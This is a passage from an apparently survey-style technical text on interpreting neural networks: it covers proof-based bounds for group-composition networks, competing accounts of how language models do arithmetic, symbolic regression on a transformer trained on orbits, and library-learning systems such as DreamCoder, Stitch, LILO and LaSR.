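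The second step takes a single run, because the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, like the 2 points in the example. The third step takes much less computation than running the network on every input. For a group of 120 elements, the number of operations should fall by a factor on the order of 120. The measured time fell only from 2.20 seconds to 0.75, presumably because overheads matter for such a small network.

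Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all of which answered correctly. The verifier for ρ-sets gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them and 0 for about half, with an average of 50.4%. A verifier that relied on the coset account gave 0 for every network. It has to assume the worst about everything that account leaves undetermined, and the possible error was far larger than the right answer's lead over the others. The coset account had ignored the bias, but the bound was still 0 when Wu and colleagues trained networks without one. The comparison included no verifier for composition by representations, an account that treats the ReLU step as a black box and so gives a verifier little to work with. Wu and colleagues report that they got no useful bound from either earlier explanation.

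The networks with low bounds often had one of two problems. In some, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution, though their vectors still lay in a two-dimensional space. In others, some pairs of ρ-set vectors had no neuron, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum by something like numerical integration. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues say they discovered these exceptions when they tried to prove a bound and failed. An average over all the networks, or a few successful interventions, might have hidden them.

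### What a bound settles

A high bound from a fast program is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good fit, because the bound covers every input and a mistaken explanation cannot raise it. For the 45 networks, the bounds show that the weights follow the ρ-set formula closely enough for it to explain nearly all of the right answers. No one has shown this for the other two explanations.

A bound of 0 is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues warn that the fault may lie in translating an informal explanation into a program, because someone has to decide what to assume wherever the explanation is vague. Their verifier for the coset explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. That explanation also makes no claim about how the neurons' values relate to each other, so the comparison tests how complete it is. The comparison does not test whether the cosets are present, which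 they are according to Wu and colleagues' own theorem.

The proof also does not show that representations are the right vocabulary. The 25-neuron example needs no matrices, because its lead of 2 points follows from where x and y send five numbers and from a list of values that all the neurons share. For the standard representation, one could write essentially the same proof in terms of cosets by adding the shared list to the coset account. The proof depends on that list and on having a neuron for every pair, and both facts can be stated in either vocabulary.

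The running time also leaves out some of the mathematics. The verifier needs to check only one pair of inputs because Wu and colleagues proved beforehand that a network of this form treats all pairs alike. That theorem is built into the program's design and adds nothing to the 0.75 seconds, much as a primitive adds only one symbol to a formula however much computation it performs. Group theory supplied many such theorems for this task, and the people who wrote the verifier chose which to use. A network whose structure fits no known theorem could get a poor bound even if it has a short explanation in concepts nobody has yet worked out.

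## Computations with no known short description

When every search returns a long or inaccurate description of a network, the computation may have no short description in any reasonable language, or it may have one only in a language that hasn't been tried. The failed searches look the same in both cases. For example, someone who knew only ORs of AND-clauses might well conclude that a parity network had memorized its answers.

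### Most functions cannot be shortened

A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit can be written as a table of 1,024 one-bit answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Programs are also strings of bits, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ strings shorter than 1,000 bits, which is fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each program produces at most one table, so programs shorter than 1,000 bits can produce fewer than one in 2²⁴ of the tables, or about one in 16 million. Almost no table can be shortened by more than 24 bits, which is about 2% of its length.

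This holds in every language, because the argument doesn't depend on what the programs mean. A different language changes which tables have short programs, but it cannot make such tables common. A million languages together could shorten fewer than one table in 16 by more than 24 bits, and each description would also need 20 bits to name the language.

Unlike a random table, a network that answers correctly on inputs it never saw in training has learned some regularity, so the counting argument does not show that any particular trained network lacks a short description. It only gives a reason not to expect one by default. Finding a short program proves that one exists, but no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in a universal language. Researchers can rule out short descriptions only in a restricted language, by trying all of them, as MIPS does with integer formulas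 of up to six symbols.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic in language models is the best-studied candidate for a computation without a short description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. They then kept the influential components and replaced the others with their average activity. On a scale from 0 (every component averaged) to 1 (the intact model), the correct answer scored 0.96.

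In the components that Nikankin and colleagues kept, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the upper half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. The team plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of operands and saw recognizable patterns. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when an operand is even or falls in some range. The team listed such patterns and called them heuristics. They counted a neuron as following a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 0.6 with the prompts that fit the heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator followed at least one heuristic.

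In this account, each neuron slightly raises the scores of some plausible answers, and the correct answer gets the largest total increase. Deleting all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was smaller on other prompts.

This description is long because every operator has its own list of heuristics, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operator serve no other. But the length may come from the types of heuristic used, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge they chose themselves from patterns that people can recognize. One of their checks also suggests that a rule such as "the first number is even" is incomplete because it leaves out how strongly a neuron fires. They expected wrong answers to have fewer matching heuristics than right ones, but wrong answers had more on average.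 In those cases, the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer.

A transformer does not have to add this way. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fully verified the algorithm of a small transformer trained to add n-digit numbers in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*.

### The same arithmetic as waves

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models, two of them also used by Nikankin and colleagues, on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It described the activations for a number a with nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and sine of a for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these trace a kind of helix.

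Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum with a different first number, inserted activations for *a*, and measured the increase in the score of the answer that is correct for *a*. The real activations raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and nine powers of *a* by only 3.09. At the equals sign, the activations fit a helix for *a* + *b*. They conclude that the models add by rotation, as in the "clock" account of modular addition.

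The outline of this algorithm has only four steps: represent both numbers as helices, move them to the last position, combine them into the helix for the sum, and read off the answer. The third step is the least certain. They suppose the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation.

A detailed description is much longer. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for 80% of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b, which takes 27 fitted numbers per neuron, or roughly 124,000 in total for a task with only 10,000 answers. Replacing the real inputs with these fits gave about 75% of the performance. The helix also did worse than principal components on three of the five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication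 by 1.5, so the activations for numbers probably contain more than waves and a line.

### One neuron in two vocabularies

Rules and waves can describe the same behaviour, because a sum of enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a finite range of numbers, and so can a list of enough rules. The lengths differ, however. The table counts the pieces needed for an exact description over answers from 0 to 199, ignoring any threshold in the neuron:

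| Activity of the neuron | As rules | As waves |
|---|---|---|
| On when the answer ends in 4 | 1 | a constant and 5 waves |
| On when the answer is from 150 to 180 | 1 | a constant and 100 waves |
| A single wave of period 10 | 10, one for each last digit | 1 |

Adding a threshold narrows the gap in the first row. The sum of a constant and three waves, with periods 10, 5 and 2, can be 0.6 when the last digit is 4 and at most 0.23 otherwise, so a neuron that fires only when the sum exceeds 0.3 follows the rule exactly. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts could therefore be a difference in notation, but the range from 150 to 180 is awkward to write with a few waves.

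In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found patterns of both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They approximated its MLPs with a transcoder whose features can contribute to every later layer, then traced which features led to the answer for "36+59=". One path works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same reasoning the model should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92.

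They consider their results broadly consistent with both earlier accounts. But some of their important features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, cannot be described with the waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark used.

Transcoder features also shaped the addition algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues extracted. A transcoder feature adds a contribution from each operand and turns on if the total passes a threshold. If a feature turns on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two totals use the same four contributions. Neither of those sums is 5, so no single feature can detect that a sum is 5. A description made of such features needs an intermediate step, such as the feature for a 6 plus a 9. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this step to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder.

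*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons for which the vocabularies of circles and rules largely agree. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write to the part of the activations that carries the sum. The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle of period 10 also gives 4. The two neurons with period 2 can equally be read as rules, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Without these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

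Deleting the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and deleting the rest of that MLP left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. They also had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving the sum around them. Because of this, they call the explanation compelling but incomplete in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where much of the team works.

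The count of 28 is not directly comparable with 3,200, because Feucht and colleagues left the other layers intact and Nikankin and colleagues averaged everything outside their circuit. Still, a group of neurons that would otherwise look like a miscellaneous list of rules has a compact description once the vocabulary includes circles, so at least part of the computation needed a long description only in the first language. The later layers, which turn the circles into an answer, have no comparably short description yet.

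### Transformers trained on orbits

Planetary motion has a known short law, so the question is whether a network uses it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems to output the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and ran PySR on its answers. PySR received the true masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between the planet and its sun.

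Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁·m₂/r². When PySR was fitted to the transformer's force predictions for five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five leave out the distance, and none contains both masses. PySR did recover Newton's law for every sample from the answers of a control model trained directly on the masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer uses piecemeal heuristics rather than a single law of gravity.

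A missing operator probably does not explain the failure to find Newton's law, since the control shows that the search could find it. But the control does not show that the library could express whatever else the transformer computes, and the formulas look like what a search returns when no suitable formula is available. The value of cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the formula with 2.19·m₁ can vary by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, the Sun would pull a given planet 900 times as strongly at the Earth's distance as at Neptune's. So either the transformer's answers hardly depended on distance or the formula fits them badly.

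The variables are a more serious concern. Predicting an orbit does not require a force. If a planet moves in a circle around a sun at the origin and covers an angle α in each time step, then

next position = 2·cos(α) · current position − previous position

This rule is short and exact, and it contains no masses. A network that continues orbits in a similar way could predict forces that depend on earlier positions, which were not among PySR's inputs. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. After further training to output the board, a network often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. These networks seem to track the legal moves more closely than the board, so describing them in terms of the board would make them look more irregular than they are.

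The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path if the sun is much heavier. The transformer read positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units (the Earth is 1 unit from the Sun), and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 units. Even a perfect Newtonian calculator could hardly have estimated the mass of a planet like Jupiter from these positions, whereas the control model received the masses directly. This could explain formulas that omit the planet's mass, but not formulas that omit the distance, which the transformer could work out from the positions.

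The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transformer does not represent Newton's force in a form that further training can easily use. It is weak evidence that the transformer's method of predicting orbits has no short description, because PySR fitted a different quantity in variables that the researchers chose. Vafa and colleagues also note that Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law from a graph network after building Newton's laws of motion into its structure.

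### A lookup table that became an integral

In "pizza" networks, which add modulo a prime, the MLP looked like a lookup table but turned out to have a compact description. Earlier work had found that the MLP takes a wave in (a + b)/2 and produces one of twice the frequency, in a + b. It had confirmed this only by running the MLP on every input, which for modulus 59 means 3,481 pairs, and this did not explain how the MLP doubles the frequency.

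Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the method by writing each neuron's weights as a strength and an angle. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with angle φ computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = ω(a + b)/2 and ω is the frequency, as in the clock account. It then adds this value to the score of each answer c with weight cos(ωc + 2φ). The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle, and the angles of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all angles from −π to π:

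∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The right-hand side has the same form as the clock score. The derivation substitutes θ = s + φ, which turns the second factor into cos(2θ + ω(c − a − b)). The ReLU removes every θ outside −π/2 to π/2. On that range the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ is 2/3, and the sine term integrates to zero because it is odd.

Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons are enough to keep the error within 4% of the peak value. The trained network has 512 neurons for four frequencies, and because they are unevenly spaced, its error is between 3% and 5%. The new description replaces the MLP's 131,072 weights with about 1,500 numbers: a frequency, an angle and a rectangle width for each neuron.

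Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the error from the weights, without running the MLP on every input. The bounds were between 48% and 70%, far above the true error but below the 100% error from ignoring the layer. They attribute the gap between the bounds and the true error to not fully understanding how errors from unevenly spaced neurons cancel. The description also does not fit every network. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and in those 100 the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

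The score formula for pizza networks, which includes the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, explained 86% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula without that factor explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to an extra term, a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency in most neurons, which helps on exactly those inputs where the pizza signal vanishes.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* explained an apparent irregularity by adding one idea from calculus to the vocabulary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) later supported the general picture with a proof about a related kind of network. It shows that idealized networks whose neurons have random angles almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the hidden layer widens, whether the weights follow cosine waves, square waves or a mixture. A good description can therefore leave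 out the exact angle of each neuron.

### Telling the cases apart

Plotting fidelity against description length, on inputs not used to find the description, distinguishes a rule from a list. A program that stores 512 entries of a table of 1,024 random bits and guesses the others is right on 75% of the table on average, but on only 50% of the entries it did not store. Each additional stored entry raises overall accuracy by the same amount but does not improve accuracy on the remaining entries. If the computation follows a rule, fidelity also jumps on unseen inputs once the program is long enough to state the rule. By this test, a formula for the transformer's force predictions should hold on samples other than the one used to find it, and five unrelated formulas for five samples suggest that none would. However, the test applies to only one program language at a time.

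For that reason a second language is necessary, and it is most useful when the two languages predict different effects inside the network. Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle, which suggests that it adds modulo 12. If so, it should represent sums of 9 and 21 identically, as September. If it instead adds in base 10 and only then converts the result to a month, the two sums should stay distinct. The team moved the activations that carry the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. Llama then answered with different numbers for 9 and 21, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. Even when the activations came from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, it gave the correct sum in 63% of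 cases.

Trying more languages also makes an accidental success more likely. By the counting argument, choosing the best of 1,000 languages should count as adding about 10 bits to the description. This addition hardly matters when the language shortens the description by thousands of bits, as in the integral account, but it cancels out a reduction of a few symbols.

Behaviour outside the range used to build a description is often the most revealing, because two descriptions that agree within the range can predict different errors beyond it. For example, all the periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. An account based on circles therefore predicts the extra 100 in Llama's answers, which a list of rules about ranges of answers does not explain. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's activations for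 numbers from 0 to 99, however, cannot simply be extended to three digits, because the main direction of the activations changes abruptly at 100.

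## Learning new primitives from programs already found

Library learning looks for pieces that recur in programs already found and adds them to the language as new primitives, so that later programs can use each piece as a single symbol. This automates a smaller step than the one people took to explain the pizza networks, when they used their knowledge of calculus to recognise that an integral applied.

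### DreamCoder's cycle

Much of the later work builds on a system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) presented in *DreamCoder*. It starts with a small language and 100 to 200 tasks, most of which consist of a few inputs with their outputs. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Search for programs that solve the tasks in the current language, trying the most probable ones first, and keep up to five solutions per task.
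2. Rewrite the solutions in equivalent forms to expose the pieces they share, and add to the language the pieces that most shorten the whole set.
3. Train a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which primitives its solution will need. Half of the training material is tasks already solved, and half comes from running random programs in the new language. The next search follows the network's predictions.

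The rewriting matters because two programs can use the same method without sharing any text. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. If the language offers only basic recursion, each program mixes its arithmetic into the recursion, so the two have no obvious useful piece in common. Both can be rewritten to share a piece, which programmers call `map`, that applies a given function to every element. The two programs have about 10¹⁴ rewritings within DreamCoder's limit. DreamCoder stores them together in a structure of a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute.

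New primitives can use older ones. On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the maximum, then the n-th largest element, and then sorted lists by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned primitives and 32 in the starting language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find the 32-call version.

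They explain the gain by saying that the difficulty of a search grows roughly as the number of likely choices per symbol raised to the power of the program's length. A new primitive shortens programs, which lowers the exponent, but it also adds a choice, which raises the base. If 20 new primitives raise the choices from 15 to 35 and shorten a program from 32 calls to five, the number of programs to search falls from about 4 × 10³⁷ to about 53 million. The neural network keeps the base small by ruling out unlikely choices.

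Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems within ten minutes; after learning, it solved 79.6% in the same time. Starting from arithmetic and a few list operations, it first learned vector operations and a general inverse-square law, then found 93% of 60 physical laws and identities. In another test, it started with little more than recursion and the basic list operations of 1959 Lisp. While working on 20 introductory programming exercises, it rebuilt `map` and other standard tools of functional programming, using about a year of processor time.

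### The compression rule

The second step of the cycle chooses the library that minimises

length(library) + Σ length(program written with the library)

This is a two-part code in which the library is part of the explanation. If every node counts as one unit, a piece of s nodes without arguments that occurs k times saves

k·(s − 1) − s

nodes, because each occurrence shrinks to one symbol and the library stores the definition once. A six-node piece that occurs ten times saves 10 × 5 − 6 = 44 nodes, less the extra bits that every symbol costs in a larger vocabulary. (If a 17th symbol joins 16 equally likely ones, those bits cancel the saving once the programs total about 2,000 nodes.)

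If only the node count matters, turning any piece of three or more nodes into a primitive reduces the total once the piece appears twice, so a primitive can be created just because two programs happen to share it.

A piece with arguments saves less of the surrounding structure, but each argument appears only once per call, even if the piece uses it several times. The definition of a cubing primitive, α·α·α, has five nodes. The primitive shortens x·x·x from five nodes to two, so two uses save more nodes than the definition adds. When the argument is x − y, each use saves seven nodes.

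### Faster compression and named primitives

Rewriting every solution in every way is slow. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) replaces that step with Stitch, a program that builds the new primitive directly. Stitch starts with an empty piece and fills it in from the top. For example, the unfinished piece `(+ 3 ??)`, where `??` marks a hole, matches every place in the programs where something is added to 3. Filling the hole cannot add matches, and no match can save more than its own size, so the total size of the matches limits what any completed version can save. If Stitch has already found a piece that saves more than this limit, it drops the unfinished one without examining its completions.

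In a small example from the Stitch paper, three programs contain 3 + (2 + 4)·2, 3 + 4·(3 + x) and 3 + x·(2 + 1). Stitch extracts the shared piece 3 + α·β, where α and β stand for the parts that differ. Each use saves two nodes and the definition adds five, so three uses save six nodes for a net reduction of one.

Bowers and colleagues report that Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and used about a hundredth of the memory, while producing libraries of similar quality. However, Stitch compares programs only as written, so it cannot find the doubling shared by 2·8 and 7·2 unless 7·2 is first rewritten as 2·7. *AbstractBeam* (2024) describes this as giving up some completeness for efficiency, and Bowers and colleagues suggest a few rounds of rewriting before Stitch runs.

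*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the cycle and adds language models. A language model writes candidate programs, given the library, some solved examples and an English description of the task. An ordinary search then tries more programs, Stitch compresses the solutions, and a language model gives each new primitive a name and a short description. LILO also rebuilds the library from the starting language in every round, so a poor early primitive can be dropped.

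One of its primitives is the set of vowels. The starting language for text editing has single letters and "or", so an unguided search would have to pick this set from about 12 million (26⁵) combinations. The language model had learned the vowels in training and wrote the set out. Stitch detected the repetition, and the naming step called the set `vowel_regex`.

The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs. The language models date from 2023 or earlier, so only the differences between rows still matter.

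| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model, unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

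Adding the library to a language model with search raises the score by less than half a point in the first two columns and by 11 points in drawing, but LILO's three drawing runs had a standard deviation of 22 points. Grand and colleagues got better evidence for the libraries from a separate test, in which they froze each one and ran a plain search with no language model. That search solved 22.0%, 29.1% and 0.9% of the tasks with the starting languages, and 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1% with LILO's libraries.

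Without names, the library made the language model much worse at text editing, and adding names recovered less than half of the loss. The names were also sometimes wrong. The description of one drawing function mentions a length that doubles, although the length stays constant. Anyone using such a library to describe a network would have to check each name against the code, because a misleading name would appear in every program that used the primitive.

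### Concepts that steer symbolic regression

A learned library can also consist of advice written in English. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) presents LaSR, which adds such a library to PySR's search. After each round, a language model reads the formulas on the Pareto front and some of the worst ones, and writes a sentence on what the good ones have in common. It also combines older sentences into new ones. In the following rounds, the language model makes a small share, typically 1%, of the changes that PySR would otherwise make at random. For each change, it is given the formula, a few of these sentences and the names of the variables.

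LaSR changes neither the operators nor the complexity of any formula. A sentence about sines only leads the search to try sines earlier. LaSR therefore changes which formulas the search reaches, whereas a DreamCoder primitive also changes which formulas count as short.

On 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, Grayeli and colleagues report 72 exact solutions, compared with 59 for PySR, though their introduction gives 66 instead of 72. The 72 matches the total after four successive runs, each using the language model more than the last and trying only the equations that earlier runs had missed. The first run is the fairer comparison because it covered all 100 equations, and it solved 67. PySR still solved only 59 when rerun in the same way, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

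LaSR's language model may have seen Feynman's equations in training. To test whether its help depended on this, Grayeli and colleagues made up 41 odd equations with arbitrary variables. LaSR's formulas had an R² of 0.913 on test data, and PySR's had 0.070. This shows that the language model's help does not depend on memorised physics, but a wrong formula can also fit closely enough to have a high R².

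LaSR's performance on the physics problems dropped substantially without variable names. A variable called θ, for example, suggests a sine or cosine. The numbers inside a network have no such names, so LaSR would probably lose this part of its advantage there. Its sentences can also be vague, such as one describing a good balance of multiplication, division and trigonometric functions, which would fit much of physics. Grayeli and colleagues warn that a sentence can help the search because of a quirk in the data and then mislead the scientist who reads it.

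### What compression cannot add

Every primitive that DreamCoder or Stitch learns is a combination of older ones. Ellis and colleagues note that programs in the final language could in principle be written in the starting one. If a search uses only + and ×, it finds polynomials, and compressing them yields only more polynomials, so library learning would never add the sine function that the search lacked. DreamCoder's curve-fitting tasks do not test this limit, because they used only polynomials and ratios of polynomials, all of which its starting operators can express.

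Library learning can still change the result when the language can express the answer, but only with a program that is too long. For example, in a language of AND, OR and NOT without named results, the formula for ten-bit parity was so long that a constant scored better. If the tasks also include several in which two bits must differ, the search easily solves those with (u OR v) AND NOT (u AND v), which has eight nodes. Making this formula a primitive saves five nodes each time it is applied to single bits, so two uses save more nodes than the definition adds. Ten-bit parity then takes nine operators, and the correct program scores better than the constant.

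If ten-bit parity were the only task, the search would return the constant program or run out of time, and there would be no XOR to extract. Learning useful primitives therefore depends on having easy tasks whose solutions share parts with those of the hard tasks.

A library can also make a poor vocabulary look better than it is. Suppose many neurons followed a wave of period 10, which takes ten rules to describe. Compression would turn the ten rules into one primitive, and every description would become short. But the primitive would be a table of ten values, which wouldn't connect period 10 with periods 2 and 5 or lead anyone to look for a circle.

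Learning primitives from the candidates generated during a search can reduce the dependence on finished solutions. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) does this for scientific software. An optimiser called Herbie generates thousands of equivalent versions of each formula, and the paper's system, GrowLibm, collects pieces from all of them, regardless of which version Herbie finally chooses. It then ranks the pieces by how much each would improve the whole set of formulas if it were available as a fast, accurate primitive.

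In a map projection library, GrowLibm found that log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) recurs in many places. The fraction is sometimes upside down, and Stitch alone would treat that form as a different expression. An expert then writes the new primitive by hand. It can be more accurate than the chain of functions it replaces, because even accurate functions can accumulate large rounding errors when chained. Two such primitives raised the accuracy of one calculation from 56.0% to 93.5%.

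GrowLibm finds which primitive is missing, and a person writes it. A similar approach might work for neural networks. Huang and colleagues' decompiler already prints a heatmap wherever no primitive fits, so a researcher could collect recurring heatmaps and write a primitive for the most common kind.

### Compressing past tasks or future ones

The library that most shortens the programs for tasks solved so far may not be the best one for later tasks. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, call the usual rule, which considers only the solved tasks, retrospective. Their prospective rule picks the pieces that should save the most over all tasks, including those not yet seen. This requires predicting the later tasks.

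They compared people with several programs on a puzzle in which one builds a pattern on a 10-by-10 grid from simple shapes and operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. Anyone can save an intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later puzzles. Each experiment had 30 participants:

- In the first experiment, each of the 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so saving past solutions works well.
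- In the second, the 16 patterns came in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden piece h, which the designers combined with another shape x in four fixed ways.

Suppose h has five nodes and the solution to the first pattern in a group, h plus x, has seven. Hernandez Cano and colleagues score a piece by its size times the number of programs that contain it. After one pattern, the first solution scores 7 and h scores 5, so a retrospective learner that keeps only one piece keeps that solution. After four patterns, h scores 20 and the first solution still scores 7. A learner that expected the group structure would have saved h from the start.

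This score doesn't subtract the nodes needed to define the piece and call it, so the six-node piece used ten times would score 60 instead of 44. The omission matters most for a piece used once. The full rule scores such a piece −1 and would never add it, but this score is positive.

In the first experiment, people's helpers and the retrospective program's were both nearly as good as the best ones chosen with hindsight. In the second, people's helpers shortened the full set of solutions more than the retrospective program's did, and came close to the hindsight choice. They also did better than helpers written by GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. A simple program that saved every finished solution completed the first experiment, but in the second it failed from the ninth pattern onward.

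This is reasonable evidence that the helpers people chose carried over to later puzzles better than the retrospective program's did. It is weaker evidence that people chose them by predicting the later puzzles. Hernandez Cano and colleagues did not build a prospective program to compare with people. They also used the helpers that participants saved most often, and pooling 30 people's choices averages out individual mistakes, which a single program cannot do. People may simply have saved shapes that looked like natural units, and the language model was the only test of that explanation.

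*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 14 patterns. Its 30 participants match those of the first experiment in age, sex and accuracy, so the data are probably the same. Programs that saved every solution solved all 14 patterns, while programs without a library solved only the first six. The time people took correlated at 0.82 with the number of candidates that a program with a library examined, but the length of the shortest solution did not reliably predict it.

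### What a library from networks would need

These libraries came from puzzles, drawings, formulas and ordinary code. Learning one from programs extracted from trained networks would raise some further problems.

The most obvious problem is the number of programs. In *Leroy*, Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024) applied Stitch to 122 Python programs, averaging seven lines, from the tests for a compiler course. They found six useful pieces, each used in two or three places on average. The collection, including the library, grew by 1.2%, partly because Python functions need extra parameters and return values. They regard short test programs as a worst case, but MIPS would supply even fewer programs. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues collected for attention heads are a more promising number.

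Shared components would also have to be written the same way in each program. Stitch would not match an XOR with x + y − 2·x·y, or match two programs that store the same total in different coordinates. Researchers would first have to convert the programs to one language and one choice of coordinates, or use a method that recognises equivalent expressions, as GrowLibm does.

Even then, a recurring piece might reflect the extraction method's biases instead of the networks' computations. Running the same extraction on untrained networks would help to tell which, because a piece that recurs as often there is weak evidence of what training produced. Causal replacement could then test whether a proposed primitive matches a part of the network or is only a convenient way of writing its output.

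To test whether a learned library helps describe new networks, researchers would need networks that were not used to build it and that were trained on different tasks. A library that had merely stored the old solutions would also do well on networks trained on the old tasks with new random seeds. For each new network, researchers would run the same search for the same time with the old language and the enlarged one, then compare fidelity at equal program length, counting the library's definitions in that length. If the enlarged language gave shorter programs only for the networks used to build it, it would have compressed the earlier results without helping to describe anything new.

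## Programs proposed by language models

Library learning adds primitives to a small language. For attention heads, Hayes and colleagues instead avoided missing primitives by using all of Python, which can express anything a computer can compute. But their search can return only programs that a language model writes, which depend on the model's training, the prompt and the helper functions that researchers supply.

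The language model in effect has its own measure of description length. A program it writes with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in the model's code, so a conventional 30-line function can be "shorter" than one odd line. These probabilities determine which algorithms the search is likely to return, though they aren't strictly a prior, because the prompt already contains a summary of the data. Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidates for 1,664 heads, or about 2.4 per head. If the model writes the right program for some head one time in ten, that program takes only 3.3 bits, but two attempts will find it 19% of the time and three attempts 27%. MIPS tries all of its roughly 141,000 integer formulas, which corresponds to a depth of 17 bits. Python contains far more programs than MIPS's language, but the language model's search covers much less of it.

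### From attention tables to Python

Hayes and colleagues summarise a head's attention weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which lists only the largest 2.5% of the weights, as pairs of tokens. A language model writes a Python function and revises it once, and they keep whichever version does better on other sentences. They also score the programs written for other heads on this head, and keep the best program.

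The published example prompt is for a head in GPT-2's first layer. In the sentence shown, every listed token gives at least 96% of its attention to itself, so a one-line function that puts a weight of 1 on each token's own position would fit almost perfectly.

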